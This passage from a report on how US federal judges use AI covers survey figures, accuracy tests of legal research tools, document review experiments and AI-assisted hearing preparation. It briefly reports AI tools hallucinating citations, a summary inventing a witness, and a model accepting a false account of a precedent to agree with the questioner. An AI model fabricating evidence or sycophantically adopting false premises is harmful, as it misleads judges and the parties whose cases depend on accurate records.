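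The official list also had gaps, and after the researchers corrected for them, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. They didn't make the same full correction for the commercial tools, which is somewhat unfair. But of the 47 apparent false alarms from Westlaw that they checked, only five were right. If that share held for all 596, Westlaw's accuracy would rise by about 4 points, to roughly 62%.

A more serious limitation is that the questions asked for the law of all fifty states at once, which federal judges rarely need. The researchers also had to cut most of the context from each question because Westlaw's survey feature accepts only 300 characters. Westlaw's 58% accuracy on these questions is therefore not an estimate of its accuracy on ordinary questions about federal procedure. The result does show that searching a trusted legal database can still produce many wrong answers.

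LawSites reported on a less formal test with more favorable results. Three law librarians put three research scenarios to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI. They found all three tools competent on basic questions, with occasional inconsistencies, but three scenarios are too few to estimate an error rate.

Thomson Reuters also tests its own products. According to its *From authority to insight*, the company's specialists grade answers from Deep Research, its more extensive research feature, against model responses. In August, Thomson Reuters (2026) described a benchmark called CoCoBench, in which an AI agent receives an antitrust complaint, researches the law on each claim and defence, and writes a memo for the client. This task is much closer to a law clerk's work than answering a yes-or-no question. But a company chooses the tasks and grading in its own benchmark, so a court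 deciding what to buy would want an independent test.

Neither Vals AI nor Afane and colleagues measured how well Westlaw's AI research answers ordinary questions of case law, although more responding judges use it than any other product, probably most often for such questions. Williams concludes that the evidence judges and lawyers need does not yet exist, because each available study covers only a few products at one moment, and none measures how serious the errors are or how often reviewers catch them. The products also keep changing, so a tool that scored 78% when Vals AI collected its answers in July 2025 could be considerably better now.

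### Does AI research weaken the researcher?

Several judges worried that relying on AI would weaken the skills of judges and clerks, even if the tools became accurate. One thought that substituting AI for legal research and analysis would begin "a sea change of atrophying judicial skills." Another wrote that judges and clerks need "a diet of research and analysis" to maintain their critical thinking. A third, whose spouse teaches, pointed out that undergraduates in 2025 will be law clerks by 2030.

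Even a judge who was neutral about AI and hoped it would make chambers more efficient was "highly concerned" that younger lawyers would lose essential research and writing skills.

Other judges saw AI as the latest in a series of tools. One compared legal AI programs to the original Westlaw, which arrived when lawyers still did their research in printed books. Another put AI in the same class as email and electronic filing. The Westlaw comparison is fair up to a point, since few people now think judges should go back to printed digests. But an AI research tool also offers an answer to the legal question, while the early databases changed how lawyers found cases and left them to read the cases and work out the answer themselves.

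Rodriguez answers the fear that judges and clerks will use AI as a substitute for research by pointing out that they could already copy the winning side's brief. Uncritical copying and pasting, he writes, "is not a sin exclusive to AI." He also often points out that attorneys were hallucinating cases long before AI. Liu and colleagues provide some support for this. They mention a made-up citation that a court discussed in 2009, and their AI checker found more than ten human citation errors in briefs from before 2022. But they add that fabricated citations used to be rare and are now a systemic problem.

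Rodriguez is right that banning AI won't make a lazy judge diligent, but the judges who fear a loss of skill are also worried about diligent people. A clerk could check every link in every AI answer for a year and still get little practice in deciding where to look. The comparison with briefs is also imperfect, because the other side has usually had a chance to attack a brief before a judge copies from it, while the parties never see an AI answer that a clerk reads in chambers.

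The harm from losing research skills would depend partly on which skills are lost. If AI already answers routine questions better than the average lawyer, as the Vals AI results suggest, it may not matter much if clerks become slower at answering them. Losing the ability to notice a missing precedent would be worse, because clerks can't catch that error by checking links. None of the accuracy tests measured whether people who use these tools become worse at research, and the survey had no question about it, so the argument that they do rests on experience and analogy.

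One very concerned judge suggested that chambers reach its own answer first and then use AI to "propose alternate legal conclusions." This would avoid much of the problem. The clerk with the 11-case memo worked in this order, and she was in a good position to judge the AI's output. But a clerk who does all the research first saves no time on it.

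## Reviewing, searching and summarising documents

Judges also use AI to search the record of a single case, for example to find out whether any witness saw a contract before it was signed, or when a company first learned of a defect. Any answer would be in a fixed set of documents, so an AI tool can look for it without knowing what other courts have decided.

A judge can ask such a tool to find a passage, summarise a document or list the events of a case in order, with dates and sources. Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025) includes searching and summarising depositions, exhibits, briefs and motions among the acceptable uses. (A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before trial.)

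### How common document work is

Of the 110 judges who answered the tasks question, 17 (15.5%) ticked "review documents," which the questionnaire explained as searching documents or asking questions about them. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) gives 7.3% (eight judges) for summarising text or audio and 5.5% (six judges) for preparing chronologies. The judges reported a similar rate of document review, 16.7%, for others in their chambers.

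Jaitley and colleagues combined these three tasks with a fourth, "analyze text or audio," into a category that came to 31.8%, just ahead of legal research at 30.0%. Combining them is reasonable because the document checkboxes overlap, while legal research had only one. On these figures, which task ranks first depends on how the tasks are grouped.

But document work's lead is probably not real. The paper presents the 31.8% as a share of judges, though it looks more like a count of ticks. The four boxes for drafting and editing received two, eight, three and five ticks, which makes 18, and the paper's combined figure for those tasks is 16.4%, or 18 of 110. If 18 were the number of judges, none of them could have ticked more than one of the four boxes, which is hard to believe when nine judges ticked at least four tasks each.

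If the researchers added up the document boxes in the same way, the 31.8% represents 35 ticks by between 17 and 35 judges. Document work would then be more common than legal research, which 33 judges selected, only if almost no judge ticked two document boxes. Legal research is therefore probably the most common task under either grouping. Among other people in chambers, it is the most common even on the combined figures.

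Document work is less common, probably in part because judges have to give the tool the documents, whereas they can type a legal question into Westlaw without revealing anything about the case. One judge allows AI in chambers only inside Westlaw or Lexis, and only for summarising large volumes of material, to avoid releasing court documents to the public. Another judge's district was still waiting for access to approved tools.

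More judges seem to be interested in using AI for document work than currently use it. A judge who was very concerned about AI still thought it could help to summarise motion papers, and one who discourages AI for legal analysis encourages it for "data summarization." Two others hoped it could read handwritten filings from people without lawyers. According to Thomson Reuters' *New judicial workflows for a growing docket*, many judges don't know what their existing tools can do. The company is promoting a set of ready-made CoCounsel tasks, for which judges upload the filings, but several survey respondents also asked for training.

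### Searching a 5,000-page record

The most detailed account of a federal judge using AI on case documents comes from Rodriguez. He presided over *La Union Del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, in which advocacy groups, voters and an election official challenged two dozen provisions of a 2021 Texas election law. There was no jury, so he had to decide the facts himself and cite the evidence for them. About 80 witnesses testified, and the record had nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcripts.

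His chambers first had to find the relevant material in the case documents. The federal courts' electronic filing system searches by keyword, so it misses relevant passages that use other words and returns many irrelevant ones. A search for a party's name, for example, would have returned almost every document in the case. Many of the filed documents were scans without searchable text. The system also could not limit a search to chosen documents or search those that the parties had submitted but not yet filed.

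Rodriguez used software from Merlin, a company that sells tools for e-discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which lawyers search and exchange electronic documents. After the court's IT department checked Merlin's security, his chambers uploaded about a thousand documents to a site created for the case, including all the trial testimony, the admitted exhibits, the parties' briefs and his own earlier orders. Merlin converted scanned documents into text, indexed everything and combined keyword search with a search algorithm, so his staff could find key testimony without writing complicated queries.

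That may have been the most useful part of the project, and none of it required generative AI. Lawyers have used e-discovery software for years, and Rodriguez teaches a law school course on it, but his chambers had lacked a good search engine for its own case.

### The intern and the machine

Rodriguez also compared Merlin's summaries with his staff's. To summarise testimony by hand, someone decides whether to organise it by date, witness or topic, searches the transcripts for the relevant parts, reads them, and writes a summary that cites pages and lines. An experienced lawyer or paralegal reportedly takes an hour to summarise about 25 pages. At that rate, 5,000 pages would take 200 hours, and Rodriguez writes that his clerks and interns were much slower. The finished summary is also hard to reuse for another purpose. If the staff organised it by witness, for example, a judge who wants everything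 on one topic has to search again.

Merlin uses retrieval-augmented generation, drawing on the trial record instead of a library of cases. When Rodriguez asked it how curbside voting (voting from a car outside the polling place) works in Texas, it answered within seconds and cited several witnesses from the trial and the depositions. An intern's earlier summary on the same subject was based on one witness's testimony on one day of the trial.

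Rodriguez found the intern's version more focused and Merlin's slightly more general. He used Merlin's as a starting point for locating evidence, and clicked through to the transcript when it seemed shallow. He writes that the intern's version would have been more useful if he had wanted text to put straight into an opinion.

He printed both summaries but does not discuss one difference between them. The intern's summary relies on pages 704 to 709 of the transcript, where the witness testified that voting from the car can take 45 minutes or more and that a private helper must sign an oath. Merlin had the whole record, but its summary does not cite those pages and omits both facts. It covers who may vote this way, how the county trains its workers, and how curbside voting differs from drive-through voting. In a lawsuit over burdens on voters, the time it takes to vote could matter more than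 any of these.

The gap may be partly due to the wording of the question, which was about the process and not about delays. But clicking on every link in the answer would not have revealed it, just as it would not reveal a missed precedent.

Merlin's answer also doesn't make clear whose view it is reporting. It describes the security of curbside voting as "considered to be on par with" voting indoors, and the citation leads to six lines of one witness's deposition. The difference between an agreed fact and one witness's opinion matters a great deal at a trial. Chronologies carry the same risk, since a tool can list a date that only the plaintiff alleges alongside undisputed dates.

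The comparison is good evidence about speed, but it cannot show which method is more accurate, because Rodriguez did not count errors and compared only one pair of summaries, which had different assignments. Merlin was also running an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. A newer model would probably write a better summary, but it would still depend on the search to supply the right pages.

In a separate part of the test, Rodriguez had Merlin draft findings of fact after he had published his own ruling, which struck down a restriction on paid canvassing around mail ballots. In February 2026 a federal appeals court reversed that ruling, and Jones (2026) wrote for the court in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* that Rodriguez had been wrong to strike down the restriction before it took effect. In a footnote, the court mentioned a newspaper interview about his use of AI in a Texas election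 case, said it was "uncertain" whether that was this case, and warned against any public perception that judges outsource their judgment. The court did not attribute any error to AI, but a judge who reads the footnote might decide not to talk about using AI, even for search.

### Chronologies

Chronologies are probably the easiest of these tasks to check, because each entry is a date, an event and a source. Rodriguez told Wu that a clerk would spend 30 minutes to an hour on one, while the AI tool makes one instantly. Magistrate Judge Allison Goddard often has AI make timelines and summarise transcripts for settlement conferences, according to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*.

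One judge in the survey wrote that AI in chambers was "mainly used to summarize lengthy documents and establish timelines." Another expected it to save time on "first drafts of timelines." Treating AI timelines as first drafts seems right, since a tool can leave out an important event.

### Checking what the parties filed

Judges can also use AI to check the parties' briefs, which cite the law and the record to support their statements. Suppose a lawyer writes that a supervisor admitted firing the plaintiff because of his age, and cites eight lines of a deposition. In those lines, the supervisor agrees only that the plaintiff was the oldest person on the team. The deposition is real and the page number is right, so someone has to compare the lawyer's sentence with the testimony to catch the problem.

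Clearbrief, the second product Rodriguez tried, helps with this comparison. It works inside Microsoft Word and scores how well the cited source supports each sentence of a brief or opinion. It checks facts against documents the chambers has uploaded, and law against LexisNexis and public sources. It can also produce timelines and summaries of depositions, and it adds the citation when a user pastes a passage from the record into a draft. Rodriguez's chambers has used it to verify briefs and to check his opinions before publication.

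He gives no figures for how often the scores are right. A clerk loses a minute checking a sound sentence that scored low, but a misleading sentence that scored high could do harm if the clerk skips the source. The scores are therefore most useful for deciding what to read first. One judge who was neutral about AI thought its best use was to analyse attorneys' filings.

Besides the chambers that may use Westlaw's AI to spot AI-written briefs, one judge uses AI intermittently, partly to get better at recognising such briefs. Another said that law clerks "AI check" briefs, which could mean that they look for AI-written text or that they use AI to find mistakes.

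Knowing that AI wrote a brief is of limited use. It may be a reason to check the citations more carefully, but an AI-written brief can be accurate, and lawyers can misquote depositions without using AI. One judge lets lawyers use AI, books or their cousin, as long as the arguments have merit and the cases are legitimate, and explained, "I care about the result being correct." Correctness is the better test, and a tool like Clearbrief comes closer to checking it than an AI detector does.

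AI also gives judges more to read. Several were worried about people who represent themselves and use AI to produce long filings. One judge's main concern was that these filings look sophisticated but are often frivolous, which multiplies the work in such cases. AI summaries would save these judges some of that extra work.

### The invented witness

One judge in the survey had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of the facts in a transcript included a witness who had never testified. The respondent thought summaries of facts sounded "useful and intriguing," but was not interested in the technology until it was reliable.

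The story includes no tool, date or case, so it is little evidence of how often this happens. It is plausible, though, because witnesses in a transcript mention many people who never testify, and a model could misidentify one of them as a witness. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* reported on interviews with 13 judges in late 2025, and invented party names were among the errors that worried them. All 13 were early adopters, and some use AI to summarise lengthy filings, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*.

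A witness invented in an AI summary is harder for outsiders to catch than a case invented in a published ruling. Anyone can look up a case cited in a ruling. The parties know who testified at their trial, but they never see a summary that stays in chambers. The trial judge may remember the trial well enough to notice the error, but a judge who was not there, such as one hearing an appeal, would have to check the record.

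Another judge objected to summaries on principle, writing that there is "absolutely no replacement for reading the materials" and that AI should never be a shortcut for a full review of the record. In *AI in Chambers* (2025), Schlegel, a state appeals judge in Louisiana, similarly advises judges to review the briefs and record and settle the direction of the analysis before using any generative AI. The guide is for appeals, but he thinks trial judges can adapt it, particularly for routine motions with few filings.

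The usual reply is that a good tool links each statement to its source. A reader who clicked on the link would catch the invented witness, because there would be no testimony there. But links don't resolve the broader objection, as the missing 45 minutes show.

How much this matters depends on what the judge has already read or heard. After a trial, the judge has heard the live testimony and mostly needs help finding it again. The risk is greater with a motion for summary judgment, in which a party asks the court to decide the case without a trial. Rodriguez told Wu that in an age discrimination case, he would begin work on such a motion by uploading all the evidence and asking the tool for statements that appear discriminatory. If the tool overlooked a manager's remark about wanting "fresh energy," and nobody read that deposition, the plaintiff could lose without reaching a jury.

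Judges with heavy caseloads already rely on clerks instead of reading every page, and clerks also miss things. One judge worried about glossing over nuance when delegating work to people, and thought AI multiplied that risk. That may be true, but the fair comparison is between an AI summary and one written by a tired clerk.

AI can also help people read by marking passages in the original document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The summaries came from older models, but the result suggests that a reader who has to check a summary against the source may save little time.

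### Default judgments in Los Angeles

The best evidence on AI document review in courts comes from a state court. Worledge and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford University, worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County on default judgments, which a court can grant when the person being sued doesn't respond. They looked at lawsuits by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond, so usually nobody points out a flaw in the plaintiff's papers. Court staff receive as many as 30,000 requests a year, spend an average of four minutes on each, and have more than a dozen legal requirements to check.

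The researchers first audited 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted a default judgment. Law students independently reviewed each case three times, and the researchers used the majority answer. In 4% of the cases, they found a defect that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10%, the court should have awarded less money, and in 32%, the plaintiff should have had to correct the papers before getting a judgment.

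If the 4% holds for all 30,000 requests, the court wrongly grants about 1,200 of these judgments a year. This estimate is rough because 4% of 188 is only seven or eight cases and the reviewers did not always agree. Even so, the audit is a reminder that the alternative to AI review is often a very quick human review.

The researchers then built a "Default Assistant." A case file averages about 55 pages, many of them scans, and the system converts these to text and stores them page by page. For each requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks out the relevant quotes and tables. Ordinary software then looks for each of these in the original file, discards any it cannot find, and replaces the rest with exact copies. The model then writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied," with an explanation based on the remaining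 quotes.

In one case, the question was whether the complaint stated the date of the debtor's last payment. The assistant recommended "Satisfied" and quoted the sentence from page 2 that gives the date as 4 December 2022. The reviewer could open that page and see the sentence highlighted.

Searching the file for each quote is a strong safeguard against invented evidence, because a made-up quotation, such as one from a witness who never testified, would not be found there. The model can still misread a real quote, and the system can still retrieve the wrong pages, although the researchers saw few retrieval failures while developing it.

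To test the assistant, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. They chose at random which students would get the assistant. The table shows how often each group was right, how often the assistant alone was right, and how much time the assistant saved the students.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
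|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

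On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. Accuracy improved most where a reviewer has to search many pages for a fact but can check it quickly once shown where it is. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though that difference could be due to chance.

There is less evidence on the worst errors. The test included 11 cases that the court should have rejected outright. Students caught nine of these with the assistant and eight without it. The assistant made a clearer difference in the 18 cases where the plaintiff had asked for too much money. Students caught 17 of these with it and 11 without it.

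The students rejected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but in a few cases they accepted a mistake on a point that unaided students got right. When the researchers swapped the defendants' names for ones that suggest a different race or gender, the assistant's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

These results carry over only partly to federal judges. The assistant worked through a fixed list of requirements under California law, and each had a yes-or-no answer that a quote or table could usually support. Some federal work is like that, but a judge who asks what 80 witnesses said about voting has no such list, and software can't confirm a broad summary by matching quotes. The students were also new to the work and had ten minutes per case, while court staff have about four. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the Los Angeles court,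 which could show whether staff keep opening the cited pages after months of mostly correct recommendations.

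## Preparing for hearings and informing decisions

The survey's question about AI tasks had one option for preparing to question lawyers at a hearing, "prepare questions for a proceeding," and two about the ruling itself, "inform decisions" and "make decisions." Of the 110 judges who answered, five (4.5%) ticked "inform decisions" and two (1.8%) ticked "make decisions."

The questionnaire gave examples of a proceeding (a hearing, a trial or a status conference, where the judge and lawyers discuss a case's progress) but did not explain the other two options. Suppose an employee suing an employer wants ten years of a manager's emails. If the judge asks AI to suggest questions, and it suggests asking how many emails there are, the judge is using AI to prepare questions. If the judge asks AI whether the request is too broad and weighs its answer along with the briefs, the judge is using AI to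 inform the decision. If the judge simply adopts the answer, AI has in effect made the decision.

Legal research is also meant to inform decisions, but 33 judges ticked research and only five ticked "inform decisions." Most judges who research with AI must therefore have read "inform decisions" more narrowly, perhaps as asking AI for its view on a disputed point.

In one public example of that narrower use, a federal appeals judge consulted an AI model on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and disclosed having done so (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). The value of such answers is disputed. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) mentions an experiment in which language models did about as well as judges at predicting the consensus meaning of a phrase, but it also cites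 research showing that a model's answer about ordinary meaning can depend heavily on how the user words the question.

### How many judges prepare questions with AI

The paper's text gives no separate figure for preparing questions, but between five and ten judges must have ticked that option, based on its other figures. Jaitley and colleagues combined "prepare questions," "inform" and "make" into a category called "decision making," which included 12 of 110 judges (10.9%). At most seven judges ticked "inform" or "make," so at least five ticked "prepare questions." The upper limit is ten because the paper puts every task below 10% except legal research, document review and "Other."

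The correct number for preparing questions is probably five. As with document work, the combined figure of 12 seems to count ticks, and seven of those were for informing and making decisions. LawNext's list of the most common tasks went down to 5.5% and did not include preparing questions, which also suggests a low number.

Only two judges reported using AI to make decisions, though the category's name is easily misread to mean that one judge in nine lets AI decide cases. Most of the ticks in the category were for other uses. If the 10.9% is a count of ticks, the category could contain as few as five judges, since each could have ticked more than one option.

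It is unclear what the two judges meant, because the questionnaire had no follow-up question and none of the published comments describes AI deciding anything in a case. They may have been thinking of minor decisions, such as scheduling, or have read "make decisions" as "help me make decisions." They may also have meant their answer literally, even though the federal courts' interim guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions.

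Several judges rejected using AI for decisions in their comments. One who permits AI in chambers wrote that "we make the decision." Another called AI "a tool, but not a rudder." A third let the law clerks take part in a trial of CoCounsel, after which the team agreed that the risks of using AI for "case research and decisions" outweighed the benefits, and the judge prohibited both uses.

Preparing questions and making decisions were the only tasks that judges reported more often for themselves than for others in their chambers. This seems natural because judges ask the questions in court and sign the rulings. But the difference is small. Two of 110 judges reported using AI to make decisions, so at most one of the 108 who answered about their staff can have reported that their staff did.

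### A hearing prepared with AI

Rodriguez told Wu that he uploads filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline and a list of the parties' claims. After reviewing both, he might ask it for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument or for questions to ask a lawyer.

Suppose a warehouse worker claims that her employer fired her for reporting a safety problem, and the employer asks the judge to dismiss the case before trial. The judge uploads the employer's motion, the worker's response and the exhibits to an AI tool. The resulting timeline shows that she reported the problem on 3 March, received a bad performance review on 10 March and lost her job on 20 March. When the judge asks for weak points in the worker's case, the tool flags that nothing in the file shows that the manager who fired her knew about the report, and suggests asking her lawyer what evidence there is that he did.

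The question is useful because a manager who didn't know about the report could hardly have fired her for making it. The judge or a clerk should still search the exhibits first, since the tool may have missed an email. If they miss it too, the worker's lawyer can point to it at the hearing. The risk to the worker is greater if the judge accepts the weak point without raising it at the hearing, because her lawyer has no chance to correct the mistake.

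Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli of the Middle District of Florida has also used AI during a hearing, to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). A judge who does this has little time to read the cases the tool cites, but can ask the lawyers on both sides whether those cases apply.

### How good are the questions?

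In July 2026, Ho and Martin spoke about AI to federal judges and others at a conference of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. They had given a model the briefs and relevant precedents and asked it for questions that a panel of the court's judges might ask. When they showed the audience one real question and one from the model, people disagreed about which came from a human.

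Sounding like a judge is a fairly low standard, though. Ho and Martin found that the model's questions followed the briefs too closely. An issue that took up about half of the briefs also took up about half of the questions, but judges often use a hearing to ask about what the lawyers barely mentioned or avoided. The model also wrote stand-alone questions, while judges on a panel often build on each other's.

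A trial judge sits alone and does not need that kind of exchange, but the lawyers' omissions matter just as much in a trial court. In the warehouse case, both sides may have failed to discuss whether the worker sued in time. Asking the tool what both sides left out would probably work better than asking it for questions in general, though Ho and Martin do not report testing that.

They did find a problem with leading questions. In a separate test, they had a model answer questions as if it were a lawyer arguing a case about TikTok. When one question included a false account of an earlier decision, the model accepted it and based its answer on it. A judge who misremembers a precedent while preparing for a hearing could get the same kind of agreement. One responding judge worried about AI's inclination to "please" the person asking.

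### When preparation affects the outcome

A timeline is close to ordinary preparation, but a list of weaknesses in the plaintiff's case is partly an argument for the defendant. If the judge doesn't ask for the defendant's weaknesses too, the preparation will be one-sided even if every item on the list is correct. Christopher Patterson, a state chief judge in Florida, told Wu that his court goes further by asking AI to analyse the law based on the filings, and that the response indicates whether something is "supported good law." Such a response is an opinion on the merits, so it informs the decision.

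Critics can argue that AI affects rulings even when the judge intends only to prepare, because the judge sees the AI's account of the case before forming a view. People's judgments tend to stay close to the first number or suggestion they encounter (anchoring), and people tend to rely too heavily on automated advice and neglect other information (automation bias). Checking the AI's sources may not correct for this, because every citation can be accurate while the selection is slanted. If this argument is right, the AI's emphasis will change the outcome of some cases without the judge realising it.

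There is good evidence that judges are subject to anchoring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review experiments that found it in professional judges, and records of real decisions also point to it. This research covers anchoring in general, so it does not establish how strongly an AI-generated list of questions would affect a judge.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions in pathology, found that people followed the AI's suggestions more closely under time pressure, and that more experienced people relied on them less. Federal judges are usually experienced, but many are also short of time, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger for them.

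The claim about checking sources is only partly right. According to Worledge and colleagues, earlier studies found that people relied more on an AI's wrong recommendations when it explained its reasoning, but that evidence they could check reduced this problem. A list of weak points with links to the record is therefore safer than a persuasive memo without links, though the links don't show what the list leaves out.

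### The judges' reply

Judges who use AI mostly say they do their own thinking first. "I'm doing my own preparation," Rodriguez told Wu, calling the tool "just an extra set of eyes." Law360 reported that several of the 13 judges interviewed by the National Center for State Courts compared AI to an intern and said they give it only questions whose general answer they already know. This is a good safeguard against anchoring because the judge forms a view before seeing the AI's answer.

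It is less convincing as a description of hearing preparation, because Rodriguez usually starts with the AI timeline. A timeline anchors a judge much less than a recommended ruling does, but it still influences which events look important. Schlegel's advice to read the filings before turning to AI would better protect judges from that influence, though it would save them less time.

Judges may also fail to report accurately what influences them. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) discusses an experiment in which 31 federal judges decided a simulated war crimes appeal. The judges were more likely to uphold the conviction if the defendant was unsympathetic, which should have had no bearing on the legal question. None mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. They may not have noticed its effect, or may have preferred not to admit it.

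### What happens when judges get advice from an algorithm

The best evidence on whether such advice changes rulings comes from criminal courts, where judges have used risk scores for years. These scores estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released. Most are calculated with fairly simple statistical formulas, not language models.

In the first randomised trial in real courts, with a sample of 1,891, some judges received a score called the Public Safety Assessment and others did not. Judges who received it followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they did not wrongly detain or wrongly release people at significantly different rates from judges without it.

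Judges would have agreed with many of the recommendations anyway, so the 70% does not by itself show heavy reliance. Other studies found that judges often override the scores, and one found that the scores' influence declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who reviewed these studies, conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance and that the effects on judges' decisions have been modest at most.

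These results are some evidence that judges won't simply follow a machine's recommendations, but little evidence that AI advice makes judges more accurate. In a study of 62 judges, only some did better than the algorithm's recommendations. The others tended to give too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address.

I doubt the findings carry over to language models. A risk score is based on a few recorded facts, and a judge can easily see what it leaves out, such as a defendant's remorse. A language model given the whole file can produce a page of legal argument about the specific case, and its omissions are much harder to see. I expect such a page to influence judges more than a score does, but the trial did not test this.

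Judges who don't use AI are also open to influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail decisions in which judges said they considered many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. The defence can dispute a prosecutor's recommendation in court, but it can dispute AI's suggestions only if the judge mentions them. Judges therefore have good reason to raise any point from AI that might affect the ruling.

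### Letting AI decide the case

Researchers have also tested AI as the decision-maker. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a dispute over a car accident that other researchers had put to 61 federal judges. The question was whether to apply the law of Kansas, which limits damages for pain and suffering, or that of Nebraska, which does not. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. In the earlier war crimes case, an older model, GPT-4o, generally followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy.

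This does not necessarily make AI the better judge. In half of the accident scenarios, the test was which state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. That test leaves room for discretion, but the experiment accepted only one answer as correct, the state where both people lived. Posner and Saran also cite the long-standing view that judges sometimes depart from the formal law for good moral or practical reasons. Posner told Wu that judges "just can't gamble" with a technology that is not fully understood.

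The results complicate the case against anchoring. If AI applies clear rules more reliably than judges do, a judge who stays close to its answer may make fewer mistakes on routine points of law. The risk is greater where the law requires judgment, because the judge may accept the tool's obvious answer without considering alternatives.

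## Drafting and editing rulings

The survey asked about drafting and editing separately, and divided each between filed documents and other writing. Filed documents include orders, opinions, judgments and jury instructions, while the other category covers writing that never becomes part of a case, such as letters, emails, articles and speeches. Jaitley and colleagues found that few judges selected any of these four options, and that AI use was rarest for filed documents.

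| | Filed in a case | Not filed |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 2 judges (1.8%) | 8 judges (7.3%) |
| Editing | 3 judges (2.7%) | 5 judges (4.5%) |

These are shares of the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks. Three to five of them had used AI on a filed document, depending on whether the two who drafted with it also edited with it. The paper's combined figure of 16.4% seems to come from 18 ticked boxes, 13 of which are for documents outside any case.

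The judges' comments suggest that much of this other writing is for talks. One judge had ChatGPT draft an outline for a continuing education program, and others use AI for speeches, slides and emails. Law360 reports that early adopters interviewed by the National Center for State Courts also found AI most helpful for administrative work, including speeches. The risk is low because the judge has to read the speech to give it, and a mistake in it wouldn't affect the outcome of a lawsuit.

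Editing is harder to count than drafting. One judge who uses AI mostly for questions about word choice and grammar described this under "Other," and may not have ticked an editing box. Citation checkers with built-in AI are also hard to classify. Federal judges Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025), who both had to withdraw faulty rulings, wrote that their chambers use such a checker and that law clerks verify its results. A judge with the same routine could reasonably have answered yes or no when asked about editing filed documents with AI.

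Drafting can also overlap with summarising. If AI summarises the earlier rulings in a case and the judge pastes the summary into an order, AI has drafted part of a filed document, but the judge may tick only the box for summaries.

The paper's text doesn't say how many judges reported that other people in chambers draft or edit with AI, but its other results set limits on those figures. Judges reported more AI use by themselves than by others only for preparing questions and making decisions. At least two of the 108 who answered must therefore have reported that someone else in chambers uses AI to draft filed documents, and at least three that someone else uses it to edit them. For documents not filed, the minimums are eight for drafting and five for editing. None of the four figures can be above 16.7%, the share for document review, which ranked second.

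The survey also came while AI errors in rulings were in the news. Neals and Wingate had explained their mistakes to the Senate six weeks earlier, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) came out on 1 December, the day the researchers told judges to expect a questionnaire. One responding judge wrote that such incidents had put them off exploring AI further for now. Another said they would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with hallucinated citations. The publicity may have made judges less likely to draft with AI, or only less willing to admit it.

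### The headlines of spring 2026

In early April 2026, Wu reported in the Washington Post that judges were using AI to draft rulings. The headline is accurate, but Wu based the drafting claim on interviews with three judges and cites the survey only for how many judges use AI and how often. Of the three, only Rodriguez is a federal judge. Samantha Jessner sits on the Los Angeles County Superior Court, and Patterson is the Florida chief judge whose court has AI analyse filings.

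The text of the article is careful, and quotes Michael Navin, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, who does not see "overwhelming use of AI by judges." But a reader who sees the headline and the 60% figure together could easily conclude that most federal judges have AI write their rulings.

The Law Reporters' *Majority of US Federal Judges Now Use Artificial Intelligence, Study Shows* (2026) wrongly states under its headline that 60% of judges "rely on AI for legal research and drafting." In the survey, 30.0% used AI for research and 1.8% used it to draft filed documents. "Rely" is also wrong for a group in which almost a third answered "rarely." Other coverage was better. LawNext pointed out that judges reported minimal use for filed documents, and Bloomberg Government named legal research as the most common use.

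The headline may fit some state courts better. Los Angeles is running a one-year test of Learned Hand, an AI tool built for judges, on certain civil motions. The company told Wu that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use it. The survey's twelve products did not include Learned Hand, and three interviews are too few to show how common AI drafting is among state judges.

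### Rodriguez's drafting test

Rodriguez tested AI drafting on the same Texas election case he had used to compare an intern's summary with Merlin's. He had already published his own ruling, which was 130 pages long according to Bloomberg Law. It set out findings of fact, which state what the evidence proved, and conclusions of law, which apply the law to those facts. He kept the ruling out of the documents he gave Merlin so that the tool could not copy it.

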